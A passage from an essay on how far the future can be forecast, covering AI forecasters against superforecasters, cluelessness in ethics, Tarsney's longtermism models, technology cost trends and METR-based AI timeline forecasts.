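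That pattern makes lack of skill an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the errors came from missing data or from chance. All the teams had the same survey data, which couldn't include what happened between the ages of nine and fifteen. No survey covers everything that might matter, such as a helpful neighbour or a landlord's debts.

Travis Martin and colleagues (2016) studied how far posts spread on Twitter, where records of users, content and past success are unusually complete. Their best models still explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated a similar network in which they knew everything that influenced a post's spread. Much better predictions were possible there, but only with perfect knowledge of each post's appeal. A small error in estimating that appeal sharply reduced the best possible accuracy.

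The researchers concluded that the limits they had found on Twitter were probably close to the real ones. This is plausible for forecasters with the sort of data Twitter has. But the simulation can't show that chance is intrinsic to the real network, because the programmers built chance into it by having each user pass on a post with a certain probability. As Laplace would have said of his urns, that probability in a real network stands for details nobody recorded, such as whether a user happened to look at a phone before the post disappeared from view.

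Each study found a limit on what forecasters can predict from a certain kind of data. Better data might raise that limit, but the missing facts may be very numerous, individually unimportant and gone before anyone thinks of recording them. A more intelligent forecaster would lack those facts too. The limits also apply to predictions about individual families and posts, so someone who can't say which families will face eviction may still estimate quite well how many will.

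### AI systems against human forecasters

Another way to look for a limit on forecast accuracy is to study more capable forecasters. AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting, mostly by combining large language models with software that searches for news, splits the question into parts and averages several answers. How they compare with the best human forecasters depends on the kind of test.

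The forecasting site Metaculus has run controlled comparisons in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. Its synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports four quarterly rounds, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals led in all four, by a statistically significant margin in three. Those rounds are now more than a year old. Metaculus's running leaderboard still had the professionals ahead of individual bots in May 2026, but it tests models without most of the specialised software.

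The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, gives a more favourable result. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and a straight-line projection had models matching superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, sooner than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind that were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters.

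The p-value for the leading system, from Cassi, was 0.41. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction roughly 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15%. These results don't prove equality, and the institute says only that parity fits the data better than AI superiority does. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the comparison also depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

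Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but experiments in the IARPA tournament support the point about teams.

Another objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. Half of a system's overall score comes from questions on prediction markets and similar sites, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, checked all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026 and found none that reliably beat the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If that is right, parity between people and machines on these questions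 means that neither has clearly improved on the market price.

Tournament wins are a different sort of evidence. Metaculus runs a seasonal cup with about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and oil prices. In the spring 2026 cup, people came first and second and an AI came third. In July, the blogger Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

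Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions, and the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. The scoring also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which favours a machine that can check the news all day. Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with one of the AI companies in the cup, calls the results more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. Still, the systems won on questions whose answers weren't yet known, so they can't have seen the answers in their training data, a common worry about tests on past events.

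On this evidence, AI systems are probably about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions a few weeks or months ahead, but they haven't been shown to be better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons, and the Metaculus Cup lasts about four months.

Much of the machines' success seems to come from gathering information. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no access to news. On the later half of the questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate, so their error was only 11% to 15% lower. Newer versions did no better than older ones, although all the models had been superseded by autumn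 2026. Metaculus's synthesis describes a live test in which removing the search tool from another system made its Brier score 3.6 times as high.

### Conditional, causal and distant questions

To choose between actions, people often need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, reported in autumn 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's experts thought the systems had since improved but were still worse than superforecasters, and were preparing a new benchmark.

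Causal questions are harder to score. Suppose a bad economy both brings the opposition to power and continues afterwards. A forecaster who predicted a weak economy if the opposition won would be right, whether or not its policies caused the weakness. Nobody can rerun the election to check, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to find the true probabilities and the effect of the change. The game is much simpler than the world, so it may show whether AI systems handle causal questions worse than ordinary ones, but not how well they would do on real policies.

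Answers to related questions can also contradict each other. A system may give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%, even though every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a second model to read a forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and adjust all the answers together. On ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, this cut the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Simply moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the score by less than 3%. So the contradictions were partly a sign that the forecaster had overlooked something on one question that it had noticed on another, and more computation on the same evidence recovered some of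 what it had missed.

There is almost no evidence of how well AI systems forecast years ahead, because good ones haven't existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge at that range, but nobody has tested this rigorously. An ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of recent decades from an AI system and then have it forecast them. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. In a study cited in Metaculus's synthesis, the Brier scores of models that only pretended ignorance differed by 52% from those of models that really lacked the knowledge.

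The systems will also answer long-range questions. Alexander asked one for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave an estimate of 7%. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was between 5% and 10%. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on similar evidence and overlooked the same future discovery.

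## What remains knowable about the distant future

Astronomers can describe what will happen to the sun in five billion years, even though Tetlock's forecasters were barely more accurate than the base rate at predicting borders 25 years ahead. Forecasts fail because errors grow or something unexpected intervenes, and for some questions neither matters for a very long time. People can know something about the distant future from regular motions, end states, physical impossibilities and averages, though each leaves many questions unanswered.

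### Regular motions

The Austrian astronomer Theodor von Oppolzer's 1887 table of 8,000 solar eclipses runs from 1208 BC to AD 2161. Such tables work because the earth and moon keep repeating nearly the same motions and very little disturbs them. Chaos in the planets' orbits takes millions of years to have a noticeable effect.

The main uncertainty in predicting distant eclipses is the earth's rotation. Astronomers can predict when the moon's shadow will arrive more accurately than where it will land, because the location depends on how far the earth has turned by then. Tides gradually slow the rotation, and movements inside the earth change it irregularly. Suppose the average day between 2026 and 2500 is two thousandths of a second longer than astronomers expected. Over 173,000 days this adds up to almost six minutes, in which the earth turns 1.4 degrees. At the equator, the eclipse's track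 would then be about 160 km from its predicted place, roughly the width of a typical track. If the error is in the rate at which days are lengthening, the displacement grows with the square of the time, so it is four times as large after ten centuries as after five.

Astronomers can give the date of an eclipse in 2500, but they can't be certain that a particular town will go dark. They also can't predict whether the sky will be cloudy.

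### End states

In a chaotic system small differences grow, but in other systems they shrink. Suppose two cups of coffee, one at 90°C and the other at 60°C, are cooling in the same room. If each cup's difference from room temperature halves every 20 minutes, the cups will be within 0.06 degrees of each other after three hours. To predict their temperature the next morning, you need to know how warm the room will be but almost nothing about the coffee. The coffee and the room will by then be in thermal equilibrium, which means that heat no longer flows between them.

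The sun's future is predictable for a similar reason. A star's development depends mostly on its mass and what it is made of, so astronomers don't need to know where each atom is. The sun will use up the hydrogen in its core, swell into a red giant and end as a small, dense white dwarf. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* puts the end of the sun's present stage about 5 billion years away. The earth could become too hot for complex life in about 500 million years, and the last stars will burn out in about 100 trillion years.

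Knowing a system's end state doesn't tell us how it will get there or whether someone will interfere, for example by drinking a cup of coffee before it cools to room temperature. Tarsney thinks it implausible that a civilisation could survive for 500 million years and then die out because it had failed to move to Mars or the moons of Jupiter. Bostrom's track hypothesis also treats history as heading for an end state, but to predict that state, a forecaster would first have to know which values will determine it.

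### Impossibilities

If nothing can travel faster than light, no spacecraft from Earth will be more than about 1,000 light years away in 1,000 years. The far edge of the Milky Way is about 130,000 light years from us, so our descendants can't settle the whole galaxy in less than about 130,000 years.

These claims hold for every possible engine, including those nobody has conceived, so they avoid the problem of unawareness, which makes it hard to assign probabilities to future inventions. An engineer today can reject any perpetual motion machine that someone designs in 2500 without knowing how it is supposed to work. But the claims are only as reliable as the physics they come from, and they leave open whether anyone will ever travel to another star.

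### Averages

A gram of plutonium-239 contains about 2.5 × 10^21 atoms, and each has an even chance of decaying within about 24,000 years. Nobody can say which atoms will decay, but the share remaining after that time will be one half, with a typical error of about one part in a hundred billion. The error is this small because chance variations in an average shrink with the square root of the number of independent events.

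The total outcome of many uncertain events is predictable only if the events are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of destruction this year. If the danger is from separate kitchen fires, the insurer can expect to lose about 100 houses, give or take 10. If all the houses stand below one dam with a 1% chance of bursting, the expected loss is still 100 houses, but the actual loss will be either none or all of them. Over long periods, wars, epidemics and inventions likewise affect many people at once. The probabilities of human events also change as people learn, whereas plutonium atoms decay at a constant rate.

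### The unknown effects of an action

People often want to foresee the distant future in order to influence it, but much of what they can foresee is hard to influence. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we know almost nothing about the long-run effects of what we do. His target was consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his argument in nine steps, which come down to these:

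1. Actions that affect who is born typically have enormous consequences that nobody can trace.
2. Many important actions do this directly, and a very large number of trivial ones do it indirectly.
3. So the foreseeable consequences of these actions are a tiny part of their actual consequences.
4. According to consequentialism, the right action is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever know whether they are acting rightly.

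Lenman argues that if consequentialism were true, we could hardly know whether Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust. Since we obviously do know this, he concludes that consequentialism is false.

Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives an example that makes the second step more plausible. Someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays them both by a few seconds, and they in turn delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' difference will almost certainly mean that a different sperm fertilises the egg. The world then contains a different person, with different descendants.

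The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that such effects may fade with time. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity depends on the action grows with each generation. MIT OpenCourseWare mentions another possibility, that history depends less on individuals than Lenman supposes, so that the Holocaust might have happened even if Hitler had never been born. History would then be a little more like the cooling coffee. This may be true of some large events, but it would have to be true of nearly everything important for the foreseeable effects to remain significant.

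The good and bad effects also don't actually cancel out. Suppose an action has a million independent later effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse. Their total will on average be about 800 units from zero, because this distance tends to grow with the square root of the number of effects. If the immediate benefit of helping the old lady is one unit, helping her has about a 50.04% chance of making the world better overall.

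The effects can still cancel in expectation, meaning in the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but Greaves points out that not helping her might do so in exactly the same way, and nobody has any reason to think either more likely. The unknown effects then add nothing to the expected value, and helping is still worth one unit.

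This reply relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle because it gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities, the same problem that affects a catch-all. Greaves answers that this only rules out applying it everywhere. Medical researchers rely on something similar when they assume no particular result before a trial, and few people would ignore their doctor's advice for that reason. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) expresses less confidence that anyone can defend the principle independently, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality.

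The reply also replaces actual consequences with expected ones. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, considers this among the ways to rescue consequentialism, though he thinks the version based on actual consequences has far worse problems than cluelessness. It seems a good enough answer to Lenman, since it gives people a reason to help the old lady, but it doesn't improve their foresight.

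### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the old lady's case simple because the unknown effects are symmetrical. In complex cases, people have some reasons to think an action's long-run effects are systematically good, others to think they are systematically bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Evaluators estimate its value mostly from the deaths it prevents among children under five. But those children will grow up and have children of their own, while lower child mortality may also lead parents to have fewer children. The effect on population size could easily matter more than the direct benefit, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't justify giving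 them equal weight. Foreign aid might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide healthcare themselves.

Suppose a donation has a direct benefit of one unit. Its expected long-run effect is +3 units on one reasonable set of probabilities and −3 on another, so its total expected value is either +4 or −2. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person should keep both sets of probabilities instead of choosing one. A liberal rule would permit any action unless some alternative is better on every set, so it would permit both giving and refusing. A stricter rule would forbid any action if some alternative is better on even one set, so it would forbid both.

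She leaves open whether this is the right approach. A sceptic could say that the donor should settle on a probability and act on it, as people do with other hard questions. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues instead that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. But even if the boundary is unclear, having no evidence about an effect is obviously different from having strong evidence on both sides.

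### How long an effect lasts

Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. The future could contain vastly more people than the present, but our ability to foresee our effects on it declines the further ahead we look. Tarsney built two models to find out whether the value at stake grows faster than our foresight shrinks.

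He considers attempts to put the world into a lasting state, such as one in which an intelligent civilisation exists. The effect persists until a "nullifying event" cancels it. This could be a catastrophe that destroys the civilisation anyway. It could also be the appearance of a replacement, such as another intelligent species, in a world where the original civilisation had died out. If r is the yearly rate of such events, the chance that the effect still makes a difference after t years is:

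e^(−rt)

For small rates, this is almost the same as multiplying by 1 − r every year. At 1% a year, about 37% of effects survive a century (0.99^100) and about 0.004% survive a thousand years (0.99^1,000). At 0.01% a year, about 90% survive a thousand years.

Tarsney then compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The alternative is research to reduce the risk of human extinction. He deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about its benefits:

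- If humanity did nothing else for the next thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving them by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, and so raises the chance by 2 × 10^−14.
- After those thousand years, if people never leave the solar system, they live a total of 6 billion healthy years of life in each calendar year.

Multiplying the two figures gives an expected benefit of 0.00012 healthy years for every year the effect lasts. To match the health programmes, the effect must last about 83 million years on average. This requires r to be below 0.000000012 a year, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding for a civilisation confined to one star.

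In his other model, people spread through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, and the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. The threshold for r rises to 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average. Exponential decay still eventually outpaces the cubic growth. At a rate of one event per 100,000 years, nearly all the expected value comes within the first one or two million years.

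Physics sets some of the models' limits, such as the speed of light and the lifetimes of stars. But r depends largely on the fate of civilisations, which people know very little about. Rees gave civilisation an even chance of surviving this century, an estimate Deutsch criticised him for making. It implies a risk of about 0.7% a year. Tarsney is reasonably confident that r will be below 1% a year in the far future, but can't rule out a rate so low that it would hardly matter over 100 trillion years. He also notes that people a century ago could not have imagined most of today's worst risks, so there may be others that nobody has thought of.

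Uncertainty about r favours the longtermist. Suppose a forecaster is 99.9% sure that the rate is 1% a year and gives a 0.1% chance that it is one in a million. The chance that an effect lasts 10,000 years is then about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Tarsney gives a one in a thousand chance to expansion into space and, if that happens, a one in a thousand chance to a rate of one in a million or less. Under these assumptions, the research is still worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes.

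He concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value, although the relevant future may be thousands or millions of years long rather than billions. The main criticism, which he makes himself, is that this conclusion can depend on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits. The scenarios that decide the result might have a combined probability of 10^−18 or less, and many people doubt that such a number should guide a decision. These probabilities are also largely guesswork. One reviewer of his paper suggested that two of his more optimistic assumptions about space might have probabilities as low as 10^−1,000.

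It is also hard to know whether the effect is good. Tarsney assumes that the research lowers the risk of extinction, but research on dangerous pathogens could also teach someone how to make them. Suppose a donor thinks the research is 51% likely to lower the risk and 49% likely to raise it by the same amount. The expected benefit is only a fiftieth as large. If people stay in the solar system, the effect would have to last more than 4 billion years on average to match the health programmes, and the earth may be too hot for complex life long before that. If they spread through the galaxy, the threshold for r falls only to about 0.00005 a year. But a donor who can't tell which percentage should be larger faces a complex case in Greaves's sense, and making the effect last longer would not help them decide.

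## How predictable transformative technology is

The result of Tarsney's comparison depends heavily on whether people ever settle other stars, which nobody yet has the technology to do. Starships would be a transformative technology, one that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Advanced AI is the most discussed example. To predict such a technology, someone would have to know whether it is possible, whether and when anyone will build it, what form it will take, and what it will do to society.

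Forecasters can be right about whether a technology is possible and what it will look like, but badly wrong about how many people will use it. In the 1960s, aircraft designers knew that a supersonic airliner was possible, because military jets already flew faster than sound, and they knew roughly what it would look like. Concorde first flew in 1969. American officials expected airlines to want about 500 supersonic aircraft by 1990, but only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service, and passengers still cross the Atlantic below the speed of sound.

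The easiest question about a future technology is often whether it is possible. Physics rules some technologies out, and nature sometimes provides a working example of others. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and human brains show that a physical object weighing about 1.5 kilograms can do what human experts do. The brain's example doesn't show that engineers can get a computer to do the same at an affordable price.

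Whether anyone will build a technology depends on money, law and rivalry. Forecasters are part of the world they predict, so a warning about a new weapon could start a race to build it or lead to a treaty against it. When the technology arrives depends on all these factors and on every idea that must be discovered first. MacIntyre's argument applies to predicting the technology's form if the design needs a radically new concept. The technology's effects depend on how billions of people respond and, with advanced AI, perhaps on the decisions of minds more capable than the forecaster's.

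### The best case for prediction

Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, yet the cost of many technologies falls by a similar percentage year after year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far such trends can be trusted. In their simplest model, the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by a constant amount μ plus a random shock n:

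yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and assumes that it will continue. Two things then go wrong. The shocks accumulate, which adds τ to the error variance after τ years. The estimate of μ is also slightly off, and this mistake repeats every year, which adds τ²/m. So the variance of the error is proportional to:

τ + τ²/m

With m = 5, this is 1.2 at one year and 20 + 400/5 = 100 at 20 years. The variance is about 83 times as large at 20 years, so the typical error, its square root, is about nine times as large. But in the doubling sequence, a small error grows about a millionfold in 20 steps.

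Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates, using only earlier data, and comparing them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors to Japanese beer. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could account for this by assuming that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. In the longest forecasts, costs fell a little more slowly than predicted.

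A watt of solar panel capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that it would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their formula gives a middle estimate for 2030 of about 15 cents, but the 95% range runs from 2 cents to $1.13. The date when solar will become cheaper than a rival technology is just as uncertain. Suppose the rival costs a third as much as solar did in 2013 and its price never changes. On the same figures, the chance that solar has become cheaper is about 10% after five years, 50% after 11 years and 78% after 20.

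I think Farmer and Lafond's work is the best evidence that anyone can forecast technology quantitatively, but it slightly overstates how well a forecaster could have done. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. They decided which to drop using the complete price records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

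A second method, Wright's law, relates cost to the total number of units ever produced instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that its predictions were only slightly better than those of the simple time trend, and that the two methods' errors were usually similar in size and direction. Both methods need a record of prices, so they can't predict when a technology that doesn't exist yet will first appear.

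### How older forecasts turned out

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked forecasts of new inventions. They counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30% of the time ahead, or six years either way for a 20-year forecast. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more did.

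In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) report a much better result. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, some of them from a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.76.

Much of the difference comes from how the studies judged forecasts. Suppose someone in 1998 forecast a device for 2020 and it appeared in 2008. Kott and Perconti would count this as correct, because the device existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the date was off by 12 years, more than half of the 22-year forecast period. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit, left out vague forecasts and removed the forecasters' caveats. So the two studies mostly agree that people foresee *whether* something will exist much better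 than *when*. Fye and colleagues add that experts' forecasts came true most often, while forecasts made with quantitative methods had the most accurate dates. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

Accuracy also depends on the field. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. The military forecasts show a similar gap, averaging 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. One likely reason is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

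None of these scores counts the technologies that nobody forecast. A list of forecasts could be entirely correct and still omit the most important invention, and Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The social effects of a technology are harder to foresee than the technology itself. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that this creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to control them. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't yet tell which changes it needs. By the time its harmful effects are obvious, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

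He gave the example of a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars were already throwing up from untarred roads. The commission could not have foreseen suburbs that are hard to live in without a car, and by the time those suburbs existed, nobody could simply remove the cars.

The first half of the dilemma isn't always true. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by several degrees, and he knew that burning coal adds carbon dioxide. He could foresee the warming because it follows from physics. But he expected the doubling to take about 3,000 years because he had no way to know how much fuel people would burn.

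Collingridge recommended that societies choose technologies and policies that are easy to correct, rather than try harder to predict, so that less depends on foresight. This is sensible where correction is possible. Vinge worried that it might not be possible with superhuman machines, in which case waiting to see their effects would be a poor strategy.

### Extrapolating progress in AI

AI has its own version of the falling cost curve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long human experts need for a set of software tasks and how often each AI system completes them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human experts' working time, at which the system is expected to succeed half the time.

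In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times for the best systems' horizons, based on different stretches of data. If a horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power 1,095/d in three years. The last column applies this to Claude Opus 4.5, which then had a horizon of 320 minutes:

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in three years | Horizon after three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
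| From 2019 | 196 days | 48 times | 6 working weeks |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 330 times | 11 working months |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 5,300 times | 14 working years |

The longest of these horizons is more than a hundred times the shortest, although all three come from the same organisation in the same month. Farmer and Lafond's errors shrank as they used more years of data, which is a reason to prefer the long record. But this assumes that the trend hasn't changed. If new training methods did speed up progress in 2024, the older data are misleading, and two years of data is very little to judge that by.

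The choice of tasks also affects the forecast. When METR revised its tasks, the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is enough to more than triple the growth expected over three years.

The measurements are also least reliable for the best systems, because the test needs tasks that those systems fail. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) points out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact.

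In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would double ten times in three years and grow about 1,000-fold, which falls between the two faster trends in the table.

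For the update, METR also tested AI systems on work that requires judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a system on millions of problems if a computer can check the answers, but this is harder when a good answer takes years to recognise.

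Critics think this gap makes the whole curve misleading. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them all, mistakes rarely have lasting consequences, and nobody has to work with anyone else. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the curve with data on how OpenAI staff use AI in their own research. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that the systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would suggest. The data cover only a few months at one company, but they measure something much closer to what forecasters want to know.

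METR's trend is good evidence that AI systems will soon complete longer software tasks with checkable answers. To predict when a machine will outperform all experts, a forecaster has to go beyond what the measurements can show, by deciding how long a task such a machine must manage and assuming that judgement will improve along with everything else.

### AI forecasts that have come due

Forecasters who rely on base rates have mostly expected too little progress in AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that the pattern has continued every year, citing a summer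 2026 forecast that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize mathematics problems that year.

There are two possible explanations for forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress. One is that they are a single mistake counted many times. If ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about one in ten trillion. But if all ten depend on the general speed of AI progress, that chance may be as high as one in twenty. The other explanation is that base rates work badly in a field where bigger computers keep producing unprecedented abilities. Only the second explanation gives a reason to raise today's forecasts. I lean slightly towards it because the errors have been in the same direction for several years.

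People who work on AI can make the same mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, describes forecasts the employee made in January 2026 and found much too conservative within weeks. The trend up to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, half the working week that Faisal reports.

Other forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI starts to speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario as AI passing the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. In February 2026 the group graded its forecasts and found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as expected, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

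Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described in 2021 how AI might develop up to 2026. His forecast was largely right, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author also worked on *AI 2027*. He predicted that American limits on chip exports to China would come about a year and a half later than they did, and he expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The forecast is impressive, but people noticed it because it did well, as they did with Campbell-Swinton's letter about television.

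Forecasts of the arrival date have moved in both directions. The median estimate on Metaculus for the first general AI system was about 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 by July 2026, so the event was still about six years away. The AI Futures Project moved its dates further, and in December 2025 it forecast an automated programmer in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the delay to the project's new allowance for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips.

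Then METR's reports in November 2026 brought the dates forward again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of the reactions, thezvi describes the AI Futures Project as more confident than he is that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He puts the chance a little below 50%. Good forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives. But if new evidence can move the central date by about four years and then most of the way back within a year, a reader should treat any single date as uncertain by at least that much.

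*METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, made a smaller forecast that is still open. It predicted that time horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on one kind of training. The reported 3.6 months is slower than 89 days, but METR changed its tasks in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

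### Dates for different events

Some of the disagreement about dates isn't real, because forecasters have different events in mind. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked about the same development in two ways. Some had to say when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could take over every *occupation*. The forecasts ought to be fairly close, but they were 69 years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute put a third version to its panel of experts in spring 2026:

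| Forecasters | Event | Middle estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI develops software almost without help | May 2031 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a long conversation test, an exam and a programming test, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI far exceeds human intelligence | July 2034 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
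| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 |

The institute's date of 2050 is its experts' median estimate, assuming the event happens before 2100. They gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%. A journalist could therefore write a headline saying that the panel expects the event in 2050, or one saying that the panel thinks it probably won't have happened by then.

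Definitions can't explain all of the gap. The AI Futures Project expected an AI that far exceeds human intelligence in 2034. Such an AI should soon be able to beat nearly all professionals at desk work, yet the institute's experts don't expect that until 2050. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development.

### Would progress speed itself up?

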